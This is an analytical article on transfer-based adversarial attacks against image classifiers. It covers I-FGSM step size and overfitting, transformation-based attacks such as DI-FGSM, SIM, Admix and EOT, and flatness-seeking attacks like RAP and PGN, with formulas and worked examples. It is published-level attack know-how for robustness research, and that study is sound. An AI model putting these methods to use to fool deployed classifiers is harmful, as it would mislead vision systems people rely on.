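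### How far the pixels move

With a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step moves a pixel by 1.6. If the gradient has one sign in seven steps and the opposite sign in three, the pixel ends four steps from its original value, a change of 6.4. FGSM would have moved it by 16.

A similar calculation gives the size of the change to the whole image. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity over all pairs of steps in a run. If every step moves every pixel value by ε/T and no pixel reaches black or white, the root mean square change is

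$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)\,c}{T}}$$

For updates of this kind, the cosine similarity of two steps is the share of pixel values that move in the same direction in both, minus the share that move in opposite directions. A similarity of 0.3 means 65% move in the same direction, and 0.6 means 80%. The table shows the root mean square change at a budget of 16.

| Steps, T | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
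|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 12.6 |

These figures only illustrate the effect, because $c$ probably varies with the number of steps in a real attack. If $c$ stays the same, most of the decrease in size happens in the first few steps. Transfer can fall in a similar way. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, the transfer rate of I-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 was 37.1% with two steps, 18.5% with ten and 15.5% with twenty.

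The cosine similarities that Dong and colleagues measured also do not settle the matter, because the formula implies that steadier updates produce a larger perturbation. Dong and colleagues compared only successive steps, while the formula uses every pair of steps, but the two measures will usually rise together. They offered the larger perturbation as a second interpretation of their results.

By a rough estimate, perturbation size alone could account for the whole gap between FGSM and I-FGSM in transfer from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152. Their experiments varied the budget from 1 to 40, and the transfer rate between these models grew linearly with it for all three attacks. With no perturbation the rate is zero, since both models label every original correctly. FGSM reached 25.3% at a budget of 16, so it should match I-FGSM's 16.2% at a budget of about 10. Zhu and colleagues found average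 changes of 10 to 11 in ten-step attacks that used momentum, so I-FGSM, which doesn't, probably changes the image by no more than that.

### More steps at a fixed step size

Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested the overfitting claim by adding steps without making them smaller. They used ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation budget of 16. At each step size, the transfer rate rose with the number of steps, levelled off and ended above that of FGSM. With the number of steps fixed, larger steps also transferred better, especially when there were few steps. The pattern was similar when they added momentum, random resizing or gradient smoothing. The apparent overfitting of I-FGSM therefore seems to come from its small step size rather than its large number of steps.

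Most of the experiments use steps of 4, so a pixel can reach its limit of 16 in four steps. If its gradient then keeps changing sign, the pixel alternates between 12 and 16. It can therefore reverse several times and still end with most of its budget used, which is impossible with ten steps of 1.6.

Both this study and *The Power of Decaying Steps* report results for I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the source, Inception-v3 as the target and a budget of 16. The last row of the table is from Zhang, Benz and colleagues, and the other rows are from *The Power of Decaying Steps*.

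| Steps | Step size | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 37.1% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 18.5% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 15.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 34.8% |

With twenty steps, the transfer rate is more than twice as high at the larger step size. Both studies used 1,000 photographs from the same 2017 competition, but the comparison isn't exact because their networks may have had different weights, and Zhang, Benz and colleagues included some photographs that their models already mislabelled. Those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points. Taking twenty steps does not in itself harm transfer much if the steps are large enough.

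The fixed-step experiment has a similar problem at the start of the run. With steps of 1, ten steps can move a pixel by at most 10, so the early rise in transfer partly reflects a growing perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that the perturbation's Euclidean norm correlated strongly with the transfer rate.

The later part of the run is more informative. FGSM moves almost every pixel to its limit, so no attack with the same budget can have a noticeably larger norm. As Zhang, Benz and colleagues point out, if I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM, the size of the perturbation can't be the only factor, so I-FGSM must have found a better direction. Extra optimisation on the source model made the perturbation more effective against other models, which is the opposite of what overfitting predicts.

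They also measured the rank of the true class after the attack. A rank of 1 means that the model still predicts the correct label, and a rank of 1,000 means that it assigns the true class the lowest probability. The rank is still informative after the label has changed, so it reflects the target loss better than the transfer rate does. As the number of steps grew, the average rank rose on both the source and the target models. After 20 steps of size 4, it was about 753 on ResNet-50 and 34 on DenseNet-121. The attack was far more effective on the source model, but it was still making progress on the target.

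A new loss function can greatly change an attack's effect with little change in its transfer rate. Zhang, Benz and colleagues subtracted the average cross-entropy over all possible labels from the usual cross-entropy loss, so that the attack would push the true class down the ranking instead of favouring the nearest wrong class. On DenseNet-121, the average rank of the true class went from 34 to 72, while the transfer rate rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%. The transfer rate may also fall while the average target loss rises, if the loss grows on images that are already mislabelled and shrinks on a few near the decision boundary.

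### Evidence that size does not explain

Perturbation size doesn't explain momentum's advantage over FGSM. FGSM already has close to the largest norm that the budget allows, yet MI-FGSM transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 48.8% of the time, against 28.2% for FGSM. Size may still explain part of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM, since momentum makes steps less likely to reverse and undo earlier ones. These results also don't show that momentum works by escaping local maxima. Momentum combines gradients from several images along the attack's path, and the parts that change from one image to the next tend to cancel out, which could improve the attack's direction even if there were no maxima to escape.

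Dong and colleagues' best evidence for overfitting comes from their results with several source models. They averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average and tested the images on a fourth. The budget was still 16, with ten steps. I-FGSM now transferred better than FGSM in all four combinations. Its success rate was 72.1% against Inception-v3, compared with 45.7% for FGSM, and 43.5% against ResNet-152, compared with 35.9%. I-FGSM's perturbation can't be larger than FGSM's, so its direction must have been better.

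The training analogy predicts this result. Ten steps of optimisation on one model usually did not improve the direction enough to make up for the smaller perturbation, but ten steps on three models did. This may be because the average of three models has fewer peculiarities to exploit. Its gradients may also be steadier, which would make the perturbation larger than that of I-FGSM on a single model. Dong and colleagues did not report the perturbation norms needed to tell how much each contributed.

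Liu and colleagues had already compared attacks of nearly equal size, using 100 photographs and five networks. One attack took 100 steps with Adam, and another took a single step along the raw gradient, both with a root mean square change of about 23. Averaged over the 20 pairs of source and target, about 80% of the images from the long attack transferred, and about 82% of those from the single step. Most of the difference came from the pairs with GoogLeNet as the source. FGSM, a single sign step of the same size, transferred worse than either.

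At equal perturbation size, then, 100 steps of optimisation did little harm. But a root mean square change of 23 is more than a budget of 16 allows. Liu and colleagues also maximised the logarithm of one minus the true class's probability. That loss cannot exceed zero, so little was left to gain once the source model was confidently wrong, and there was perhaps less opportunity to overfit than with cross-entropy.

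One result in *The Power of Decaying Steps* does not favour longer optimisation. AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that Croce and Hein developed, transferred less often than I-FGSM to all six targets (13.9% against 18.5% on Inception-v3), even though their adaptive method does not use steps of ε/T. However, AutoAttack is designed to make the source model wrong and tries no further attacks on an image once one has succeeded, so its images need not have an especially high source loss or use the full budget.

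Stronger evidence comes from targets that respond differently to the same images. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) varied the number and size of the steps in an attack on Inception-v3 that combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 raised the average transfer rate to undefended networks by 6.9 percentage points. The transfer rate to networks trained to resist attacks rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. Larger steps worked better against undefended networks and worse against defended ones.

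Perturbation size alone can't explain this difference, because both groups of networks received the same images. The later steps apparently exploited features that Inception-v3 shares with other undefended networks but not with the defended ones. The same attack may therefore overfit relative to some targets and not others. I-FGSM also transferred less well with more steps in models that combine sound and video. According to *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, momentum reduced this problem but did not prevent it in long runs.

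### Separating step count, step size and norm

An experiment to test whether taking more steps harms transfer would have to vary the number of steps independently of the step size and compare perturbations of equal norm. One could run the plain attack with, for example, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps at each of several step sizes, always from the same source model and photographs, and record the source loss, the loss on several targets and the norm of the perturbation after every step.

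The simplest way to equalise the norms is to lower FGSM's budget until its perturbation is as large as that of the iterative attack. Another is to push every pixel of the finished image to its limit in whichever direction it has moved:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(x_T - x)$$

The attacks would then all have nearly the same norm as FGSM and differ only in their pattern of signs. (Pixels with no net change would need a rule, such as a random sign.) Stretching an image this way can lower its source loss, so both methods would be worth trying, with the losses measured again afterwards. If the fall in transfer disappears at equal norm, the size of the perturbation caused it. If the target loss still falls as the number of steps grows while the source loss rises, the attack is overfitting.

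Recent work varies some of these quantities but does not equalise the norm. *The Power of Decaying Steps* compares ordinary MI-FGSM with a version whose step sizes can only decrease. With ten steps, the decreasing version raised the transfer rate from 36.3% to 41.3% for attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3. But its step-size setting also includes a multiplier between 2 and 4, which the researchers tuned to balance transfer against visibility. The gain may therefore come from larger early steps as well as the decay.

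*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) varied the constant that sets the step size from 0.5 to 2.0. Transfer was best near 1.5 and declined with larger steps. The paper suggests that somewhat larger steps add useful randomness, while very large ones make the gradient a poor guide. The improvement up to 1.5 could equally come from a larger perturbation. The decline beyond 1.5 is harder to explain by perturbation size, because larger steps generally leave pixels closer to their limits. This suggests that step size has an effect of its own. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of steps at a fixed step size. Many of the attacks they tested improved until about 50 steps and then levelled off, although MI-FGSM did not gain from the extra steps.

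## How an input transformation changes the function being climbed

DI-FGSM, the diverse-inputs attack of Xie and colleagues, differs from the plain attack only in that, at some steps, it computes the gradient on a resized and padded copy of the current image. It therefore climbs an average of the losses on many altered copies, and a local maximum of the source loss is not necessarily a maximum of that average.

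### One step of DI-FGSM

Suppose the current image $x_t$ measures 299 by 299 pixels. One step of the attack goes as follows.

1. With probability $1-p$, the attack leaves the image as it is. With probability $p$, it draws a size $r$ between 299 and 329, resizes the image to $r$ by $r$ pixels, and places it at a random position in a 330 by 330 frame of zeros.
2. It feeds the result to the source model and computes the cross-entropy loss for the true class.
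3. It works back through the padding and resizing to find the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels of $x_t$ itself.
4. It takes a sign step on $x_t$ with this gradient and clips the result, as the plain attack does.

If $T$ stands for the random transformation, including the case in which nothing happens, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_t), y))\}$$

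The third stage is simpler than it may look. Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, and padding adds constants. For any single draw, the transformation therefore has the form $T(x) = Ax + b$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J(T(x), y) = A^{\top}\, \nabla J \big|_{T(x)}$$

For example, a transformation might stretch an image of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, to three pixels and add a zero on the left, so the model receives $(0,\ a,\ (a+b)/2,\ b)$. Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to these four inputs are +0.7, −0.2, +0.6 and −0.1. The first has no effect, because the padding doesn't depend on the image. The derivative for $a$ is −0.2 from its direct copy plus half of 0.6 from the middle pixel, or +0.1. The derivative for $b$ is −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2. A gradient ascent step therefore increases both pixels, although the derivative at each pixel's direct copy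 is negative.

Xie and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, the budget to 15 and the step size to 1, with about 19 steps. If every position in the frame is possible, there are 11,439 combinations of size and position, and a typical run uses nine or ten of them. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, and found that resizing and padding transferred best.

The transformed copies exist only during the attack. The target model receives the finished image without any resizing or padding. The budget limits only $x_t$, so the copies can exceed it. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels can change the value at a given position by far more than 15.

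### An average climbed by noisy steps

For a fixed image, the average loss over all the random choices in a step is

$$F(x) = (1-p)\,J(x, y) + p\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[J(T(x), y)\big]$$

where the expectation covers only the draws that do transform the image. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient computed in one step is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $F$. An attack that took small steps along this raw gradient would be doing stochastic gradient ascent on $F$, much as a network trained on random batches of photographs descends its average loss over the whole collection.

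At $p = 0$, $F$ is the source loss and the attack is I-FGSM. At $p = 1$, the attack never computes a gradient on the untransformed image. At $p = 0.5$, the source loss has half the weight in $F$, so a narrow peak in the source loss keeps at least half its height in $F$.

Taking the sign of the gradient can make an attack move a pixel in the direction that lowers $F$. Suppose that three quarters of the draws give a pixel a derivative of +1 and the rest give −5. The average derivative is −0.5, so raising the pixel lowers $F$. But an attack that makes one draw per step and keeps only the sign will raise the pixel in three steps out of four, because it follows the more frequent sign. An attack that averages many gradients before taking the sign follows the mean. Momentum falls between the two, because its running total combines gradients from successive draws. Wang and colleagues use the momentum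 attack, MI-FGSM, as the default base for the transformed attacks in their 2026 benchmark.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced explicit averaging under the name Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Their purpose was different. They wanted an altered object to fool one known classifier from many angles and in varying light, so they maximised

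$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\log p_{c}(T(x')) - \lambda\, d(T(x'), T(x))\big]$$

Here $c$ is the wrong label the attack aims for, $d$ is the visible difference between the altered and original objects after transformation, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. For a solid object, $x$ is the pattern on its surface and $T$ renders the object in a random pose. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface pixels plus a constant, so the gradient passes back to the surface pattern just as it passes back through resizing.

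In "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", Athalye et al. averaged the loss over 40 renderings at each step. Rendering new poses took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of the previous batch and added at least eight new poses. They 3D-printed a turtle made this way and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. A transfer attack has a fixed perturbation budget, so widening the range probably lowers the loss it can reach on each transformed copy.

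Xie and colleagues list one difference between DI-FGSM and EOT as DI-FGSM's lack of an expectation step. With the same transformations and no penalty on visible difference, both methods would have the same average as their objective but differ in how accurately they estimate its gradient. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the typical error by $\sqrt{n}$, which is the usual reason for using several copies per step. Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) say in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* that parallel draws reduce the instability caused by random transformations.

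### Scaled copies and the idea of a free ensemble

Some attacks replace the random draw with a fixed set of copies. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, divide all the pixel values by powers of two and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J(x/2^i, y)$$

The scale-invariant method (SIM) uses five copies of the input, divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. It computes the average exactly and adds no random noise.

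SIM builds on the finding that attacking several source models at once improves transfer. Lin and colleagues call a transformation loss-preserving if $J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$ for every image $x$. Applying such a transformation before the source model $f$ gives a new model, $f(T(x))$, that classifies about as well as $f$. They call this model augmentation, since it gives the attacker several models from one trained model. To check that scaling is loss-preserving, they measured the average loss of four networks on 1,000 photographs at scale factors from 0.1 to 2.0, and found it stable between 0.1 and 1.3. The smallest copy in their attack has a scale factor of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is slightly below the range they tested.

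A transformation that preserved the loss exactly would be useless. If $J(T(x), y)$ equalled $J(x, y)$ for every image, the two functions would have the same gradient everywhere and averaging them would change nothing. Ideally, the transformation would preserve the loss on ordinary photographs, so that the transformed copies still carry useful information about the true class, but change it on images that exploit some quirk of the source model.

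Evidence supports both parts of this claim. Lin and colleagues measured stability on unaltered photographs. Xie and colleagues were prompted by earlier findings that simple transformations can make adversarial images harmless. The transformed loss of such an image can therefore be well below its source loss.

### Shifted copies and the convolved gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, average over copies of the picture that they move horizontally and vertically. They had noticed that networks with defences rely on different regions of a picture from those that ordinary networks use, and they wanted a perturbation that depended less on the source model's regions. If $T_{ij}$ moves the picture by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, their objective is

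$$\sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x), y)$$

With shifts of up to seven pixels, this needs 225 gradients per step. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J \big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\big)$$

In other words, the attack would compute a gradient on each shifted picture, move that gradient back by the same distance, and add up the results. To avoid the cost, Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient on a shifted picture is nearly the same as the gradient on the original. One gradient is then enough. The attack makes shifted copies of it and adds them with the weights $w_{ij}$, which amounts to convolving the gradient with a kernel $W$:

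$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have gradients of +4, −1 and +3, and the kernel's weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The smoothed gradient of the middle pixel is 1 − 0.5 + 0.75 = +1.25, so its value now increases along with its neighbours'. Dong and colleagues compared uniform weights with two kernels that give larger shifts less weight, and chose a Gaussian. They used a 15 by 15 kernel against defended networks and a 7 by 7 kernel against ordinary ones, whose important regions are more alike. The resulting perturbations are visibly smoother.

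The stated justification for the approximation is that convolutional networks are nearly insensitive to small shifts, but this insensitivity implies a different result. If shifting any image three pixels to the right leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient also shifts three pixels to the right. Shifting it back restores the original gradient, so averaging over all shifts gives the original gradient with no smoothing. The approximation instead requires the gradient to stay in place while the image moves. Both conditions can hold only if the gradient is already so smooth that the convolution hardly changes it.

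Their experiment doesn't settle whether the convolved gradient approximates the true average gradient. They shifted 1,000 photographs by up to ten pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks varied smoothly, but they did not compare gradients. A direct test would compute all 225 gradients for some adversarial images and measure how often the sign of their average matches the sign of the convolved gradient. The convolved attack transfers well to defended networks, but that could be simply because smooth perturbations transfer better. The attack uses only the gradient of the source loss at the current image, which gives it no information about the loss on any shifted copy.

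### Mixed, block-wise and learned transformations

Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, add a faint second photograph to each copy. If $x'$ is a photograph from another class, the attack averages the gradients of

$$J\big(\gamma_i\,(x + \eta x'), y\big), \qquad \gamma_i = 1/2^i$$

Admix adds other photographs to the image at strength η = 0.2, so an added photograph can raise a pixel value by up to 51 before scaling, more than three times the usual budget of 16. Admix therefore computes gradients well outside the region the budget allows for the adversarial image. Each step uses three added photographs and five scales, for 15 gradients in all. With η = 0, the attack reduces to SIM.

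Admix is based on mixup, a training method that blends two photographs and their labels. Used directly in an attack, mixup cut the success rate on the source model from 100% to 71.8% and hardly improved transfer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because mixup treats the two photographs equally, so the second can dominate the gradient, and because blending the labels directs part of the attack at the second photograph's class. Admix always gives the second photograph less weight and keeps only the first one's label.

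The cost of one step varies widely between these attacks.

| Attack | What it computes gradients on | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | one randomly resized and padded copy, or the image itself | 1 |
| Translation-invariant | the image itself, followed by a convolution | 1 (225 without the approximation) |
| SIM | five scaled copies | 5 |
| Admix | five scaled copies with each of three added photographs | 15 |
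| EOT for solid objects | random renderings | 40 |

Block-wise attacks change different parts of the image in different ways. Wang and colleagues describe three in their benchmark: the structure-invariant attack (SIA) splits the image into blocks and applies a random transformation to each, block shuffle and rotation (BSR) shuffles and rotates the blocks, and MaskBlock blanks out blocks in turn. DeCoWA, a related attack, warps the image elastically. The chain rule applies as before. In BSR, it returns each block's gradient to the block's original position. In MaskBlock, a blanked block gets no gradient from that copy, only from the other copies.

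Other attacks learn which transformations to use, so the averaged function depends on the learning objective. ATTA trains a network to imitate the transformation that best removes the perturbation, then attacks through it, which concentrates the attack on copies where it is doing badly. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed L2T, which at each step samples several combinations of operations such as cropping, rotating and scaling, and averages their gradients. It then adjusts the sampling probabilities to favour operations that gave a high loss on the source model, so unlike ATTA it concentrates on copies where the attack is already doing well.

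L2T changes its probabilities after every step, so it climbs a slightly different average each time. There are too many sequences of operations to try them all. With five operations and ten steps, there are 9,765,625 sequences even if each step uses only one operation.

Yuan and colleagues' Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL) also uses information from other models. They trained a network to predict the share of a set of other models that the finished image would fool, given the photograph and a list of transformations. Before the first attack step, AITL adjusts the list to raise this predicted share. If AITL transfers better than DI-FGSM, averaging may be only part of the reason, because AITL chooses its transformations using data on what fools models other than the source.

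### A narrow peak on a broad slope

An example with a single pixel shows how averaging can help, and what it has to assume. Let $x$ be the change to the pixel, which may be anything from 0 to 5, and let the two losses be

$$J_{\text{source}}(x) = 0.5x + \max(0,\ 1.5 - 3|x-2|), \qquad J_{\text{target}}(x) = 0.5x$$

Both losses rise steadily with $x$. The source loss also has a narrow peak between 1.5 and 2.5, where it climbs with a slope of 3.5 to a height of 2.5 at $x = 2$ and then falls with a slope of −2.5.

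The plain attack starts at $x = 0.1$ with a step size of 0.25. The slope is positive for the first eight steps, which take $x$ to 2.10. The slope there is negative, so the attack steps back to 1.85, where the slope is positive again. It alternates between these two points for the rest of the run, with a source loss of 1.975 or 2.25 and a target loss of 0.925 or 1.05.

Now suppose the attack climbs the average source loss over all shifts of up to 2 in either direction. (A shift here is a number added to the pixel value, as in Admix, rather than a sideways movement of the picture. The formula for the source loss applies outside the range from 0 to 5 too.) The slope of this average is the difference between the losses at the two ends of the window, divided by the window's width:

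$$F'(x) = \frac{J_{\text{source}}(x+2) - J_{\text{source}}(x-2)}{4}$$

For $x$ between 0.5 and 3.5, both ends of the window lie outside the peak, and the slope is 0.5. The slope is lowest at $x = 4$, where the left end of the window is at the top of the peak. The source loss is 2.5 at the left end and 3 at the right end, so the slope is 0.125. Because the slope is always positive, the attack moves up at every step until it reaches the limit of 5 on the twentieth step.

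| $x$ | Source loss | Average over shifts of ±2 | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1.85 | 1.975 | 1.11 | 0.925 |
| 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| 2.60 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| 4.10 | 2.05 | 2.11 | 2.05 |
| 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The source loss falls from 2.25 to 1.30 as the attack crosses the far side of the peak, while the averaged loss and the target loss keep rising. The source loss is 2.5 both at the top of the peak ($x = 2$) and at the limit ($x = 5$), but the target loss is 1 at the peak and 2.5 at the limit, so the source loss does not distinguish the two points.

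For shifts of up to $s$ in either direction, the lowest slope of the average is $0.5 - 0.75/s$, which is positive only if $s$ is greater than 1.5. This means the broad slope has to rise by more than the height of the peak across the whole window. With shifts of only ±1, the average still has a local maximum at about $x = 2.83$. An attack on that average ends up alternating between $x = 2.60$ and $x = 2.85$, where the target loss is 1.30 and 1.425 respectively. Both are better than the plain attack's result but far from the best possible.

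If the attack instead makes one random draw per step, with shifts of ±2, it steps backward with probability 1/8 for any $x$ between 0.5 and 4, because the downhill side of the peak takes up 0.5 of a window 4 wide. It still reaches 5, in about 25 steps on average instead of 20. With shifts of ±1, the probability of a backward step is never more than 1/4, so this attack also gets past the maximum at 2.83 that stops the fully averaged attack. Just beyond that point, the average slope is negative because a few draws give −2.5, but most draws give +0.5, and taking the sign gives every draw equal weight.

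For the same reason, averaging a few draws can make the steps less reliable. With shifts of ±2 and $x$ between 0.5 and 3.5, averaging five draws before taking the sign raises the probability of a backward step from 12.5% to about 31%, because one draw of −2.5 outweighs four of +0.5. With 40 draws, the number used in EOT, the probability falls to about 2%.

DI-FGSM usually sets $p$ to 0.5, so half the draws leave $x$ unshifted. On the far side of the peak, the slope of $F$ is then $0.5(-2.5) + 0.5(0.5) = -1$, so $F$ still has a maximum at $x = 2$ with shifts of ±2. An attack that followed the exact gradient of $F$ would get stuck there, as the plain attack does. An attack that uses one draw per step instead gets from 2.10 to 2.60 in about 11 steps on average, and rarely goes back after that.

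The usual explanation is that transformations remove local maxima or steer the attack around them. In this example, full averaging over a wide range removes the maximum. With a narrower range, or with $p$ at 0.5, the maximum remains and the random steps carry the attack over it. Momentum would also carry the attack over it, without any transformation. With a decay factor of 1, the running total is 8 when the attack reaches 2.10, and the two negative gradients on the far side only reduce it to 6. FGSM avoids the maximum by going from 0.1 to the limit in one step.

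The example works because the target model lacks the narrow peak but shares the broad slope. If the target had the same peak, the plain attack's target loss would be 1.975 or 2.25, not far below the 2.5 at the limit, so escaping the peak would help little. If the target loss instead sloped the other way, as $2.5 - 0.5x$, averaging would do harm, because the loss would be 1.575 or 1.45 where the plain attack ends up and zero at $x = 5$.

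Xie and colleagues suggest that real networks may share slopes because their decision boundaries are similar. They hypothesise that an image that stays adversarial under small transformations lies in a larger region of wrong labels, which is more likely to overlap with such a region in another network. They left testing this to later work. The hypothesis also depends on a link between staying adversarial after resizing and fooling a different model, and the attack optimises only for staying adversarial after resizing.

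## Sharp and flat maxima

Averaging over altered copies can separate harmful maxima from useful ones only if the maxima specific to the source model are sharp and those it shares with other models are flat. The one-pixel example in the previous section assumed this. Many attacks since 2022 make the same assumption and search for flat maxima directly. Their high transfer rates are now the main argument for the assumption.

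Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) suggest in *LGV* why flat maxima might transfer. They suppose that the target loss is roughly the source loss shifted slightly. An image at the top of a narrow source peak would then miss the target's peak, while an image on a broad one would still be near the top. They find this assumption most plausible when the two models have the same or similar architectures. But the hypothesis doesn't rule out a broad maximum that only the source model has, or a narrow one that both models share.

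### Three measures of flatness

Let $J$ be the source loss and $u$ a change to the image no longer than a small radius $\xi$. Researchers use three measures of how sharp the loss is at an image $x$. The first is the largest drop in loss within the radius:

$$D_\xi(x) = \max_{\|u\| \le \xi}\,\big[J(x) - J(x+u)\big]$$

The second is the largest gradient norm within the radius, multiplied by the radius:

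$$G_\xi(x) = \xi \max_{\|u\| \le \xi} \|\nabla J(x+u)\|_2$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, call these zeroth-order and first-order flatness. The third measure is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The trace adds up the curvature along every pixel value:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Three one-pixel losses show that the measures can disagree. Each loss has a maximum of 10 at $x = 0$, and the radius is 1. For the third loss, the budget excludes positive values of $x$.

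| Loss | Largest drop | Radius × largest gradient | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 - x^2/20$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| $10 - x^2$ | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| $10 + 2x$, with $x \le 0$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three measures rank the first maximum as flatter than the second. The third is the sharpest by its largest drop but perfectly flat by its trace. It is a maximum only because the budget cuts off a slope, which often happens in transfer attacks.

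If $\xi$ is a Euclidean distance, the largest drop cannot exceed the second measure, because the size of the gradient limits how fast the loss can fall. But the second measure can be much larger than the drop. For example, a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.02 but has slopes of up to 10.

These numbers mean little without the value of the loss. The loss is very flat around a photograph that the model labels correctly and with high confidence, but that photograph is not an adversarial example. Gubri and colleagues note that a loss with no gradient anywhere would be the flattest possible and would defeat any gradient attack. The numbers also depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits by ten leaves every label unchanged but, where the loss is high, makes the loss and its gradient about ten times smaller.

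All three measures describe what happens when the image changes and the model's weights stay fixed. Flatness in weight space instead describes how much the loss on a set of images changes when the weights change, so it is a property of a model rather than of one adversarial image. Interest in flatness began with weights, because networks in flat regions of the training loss often seemed to generalise better. Researchers then applied the idea to attacks by treating the pixels of an adversarial image as analogous to the weights.

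### What small random changes reward

A second-order expansion shows why averaging favours flat regions. For a small change $u$,

$$J(x+u) \approx J(x) + \nabla J(x)^{\top} u + \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} H(x)\, u$$

Suppose each pixel value changes independently by a random amount between $-r$ and $r$. The average change is zero, so the gradient term disappears. The products of changes to different pixels also average to zero, and the square of each change averages $r^2/3$. This leaves

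$$\mathbb{E}\,J(x+u) \approx J(x) + \frac{r^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

The trace is normally negative at a peak, so averaging lowers the peak, and it lowers sharp peaks more. With $r = 1$, the averaged loss is 9.98 at the first peak in the table and 9.67 at the second. The first is therefore the better target for an attack on the averaged loss, although the source loss is 10 at both. Averaging does not penalise slope, so the third maximum stays at 10, because the higher losses beyond the limit balance the lower ones inside it.

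The formula only holds for small changes. Several attacks sample much more widely, one of them up to three times the budget, or 48 on the 0–255 scale. At that radius the formula would give the second peak an average loss of −758, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative. An average over such a wide range depends on the broad shape of the loss and hardly at all on the curvature at the maximum.

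Resizing is not a small change in this sense, because moving a picture by even one pixel can change some values by far more than the budget. The resized and padded copy also has a different number of pixels from the original, so no $u$ turns one into the other.

A different decomposition is more useful here. For a photograph $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ and a transformation $T(x) = Ax + b$,

$$T(x + \delta) = T(x) + A\delta$$

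Resizing gives the source model a different version of the photograph and a blended version of the perturbation. If two neighbouring pixels have perturbations of +16 and −16, a new pixel halfway between them has a perturbation of 0. If both have +16, the new pixel also has +16. Resizing therefore weakens patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel and preserves coarse ones. It favours perturbations that still work after they have been blended and the picture has moved. The loss could still have a narrow peak around each transformed copy, and the expansion gives no reason to expect a flat maximum at the untransformed image.

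### Attacks that seek flatness

Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, is built on the largest drop. It looks for the image whose worst neighbour has the highest loss:

$$\max_x \min_{\|u\| \le \xi} J(x+u) = \max_x\,\big[J(x) - D_\xi(x)\big]$$

At each step, an inner search follows the loss downhill from the current image to a neighbour with a low loss. The attack computes the gradient there and uses it to update the current image. The name comes from the inner search, which moves the loss in the opposite direction to the attack.

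Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), which Ge and colleagues proposed in 2023, subtracts a multiple of the gradient norm from the loss and maximises $J - \lambda\|\nabla J\|_2$. The gradient of this objective contains the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for an image. But the attack only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector, and it can estimate that from two gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient at the current image and $g^-$ the gradient a short distance $k$ downhill, at $x - k\,g/\|g\|$. Then

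$$\nabla\big(J - \lambda\|\nabla J\|\big) = g - \lambda\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|} \approx \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{k}\Big)\,g + \frac{\lambda}{k}\,g^-$$

The penalty therefore in effect mixes the current gradient with one taken slightly downhill. When $\lambda = k$, only the downhill gradient remains, and the update is the same as RAP's with a one-step inner search. The two attacks thus make similar updates, although they start from different measures of flatness.

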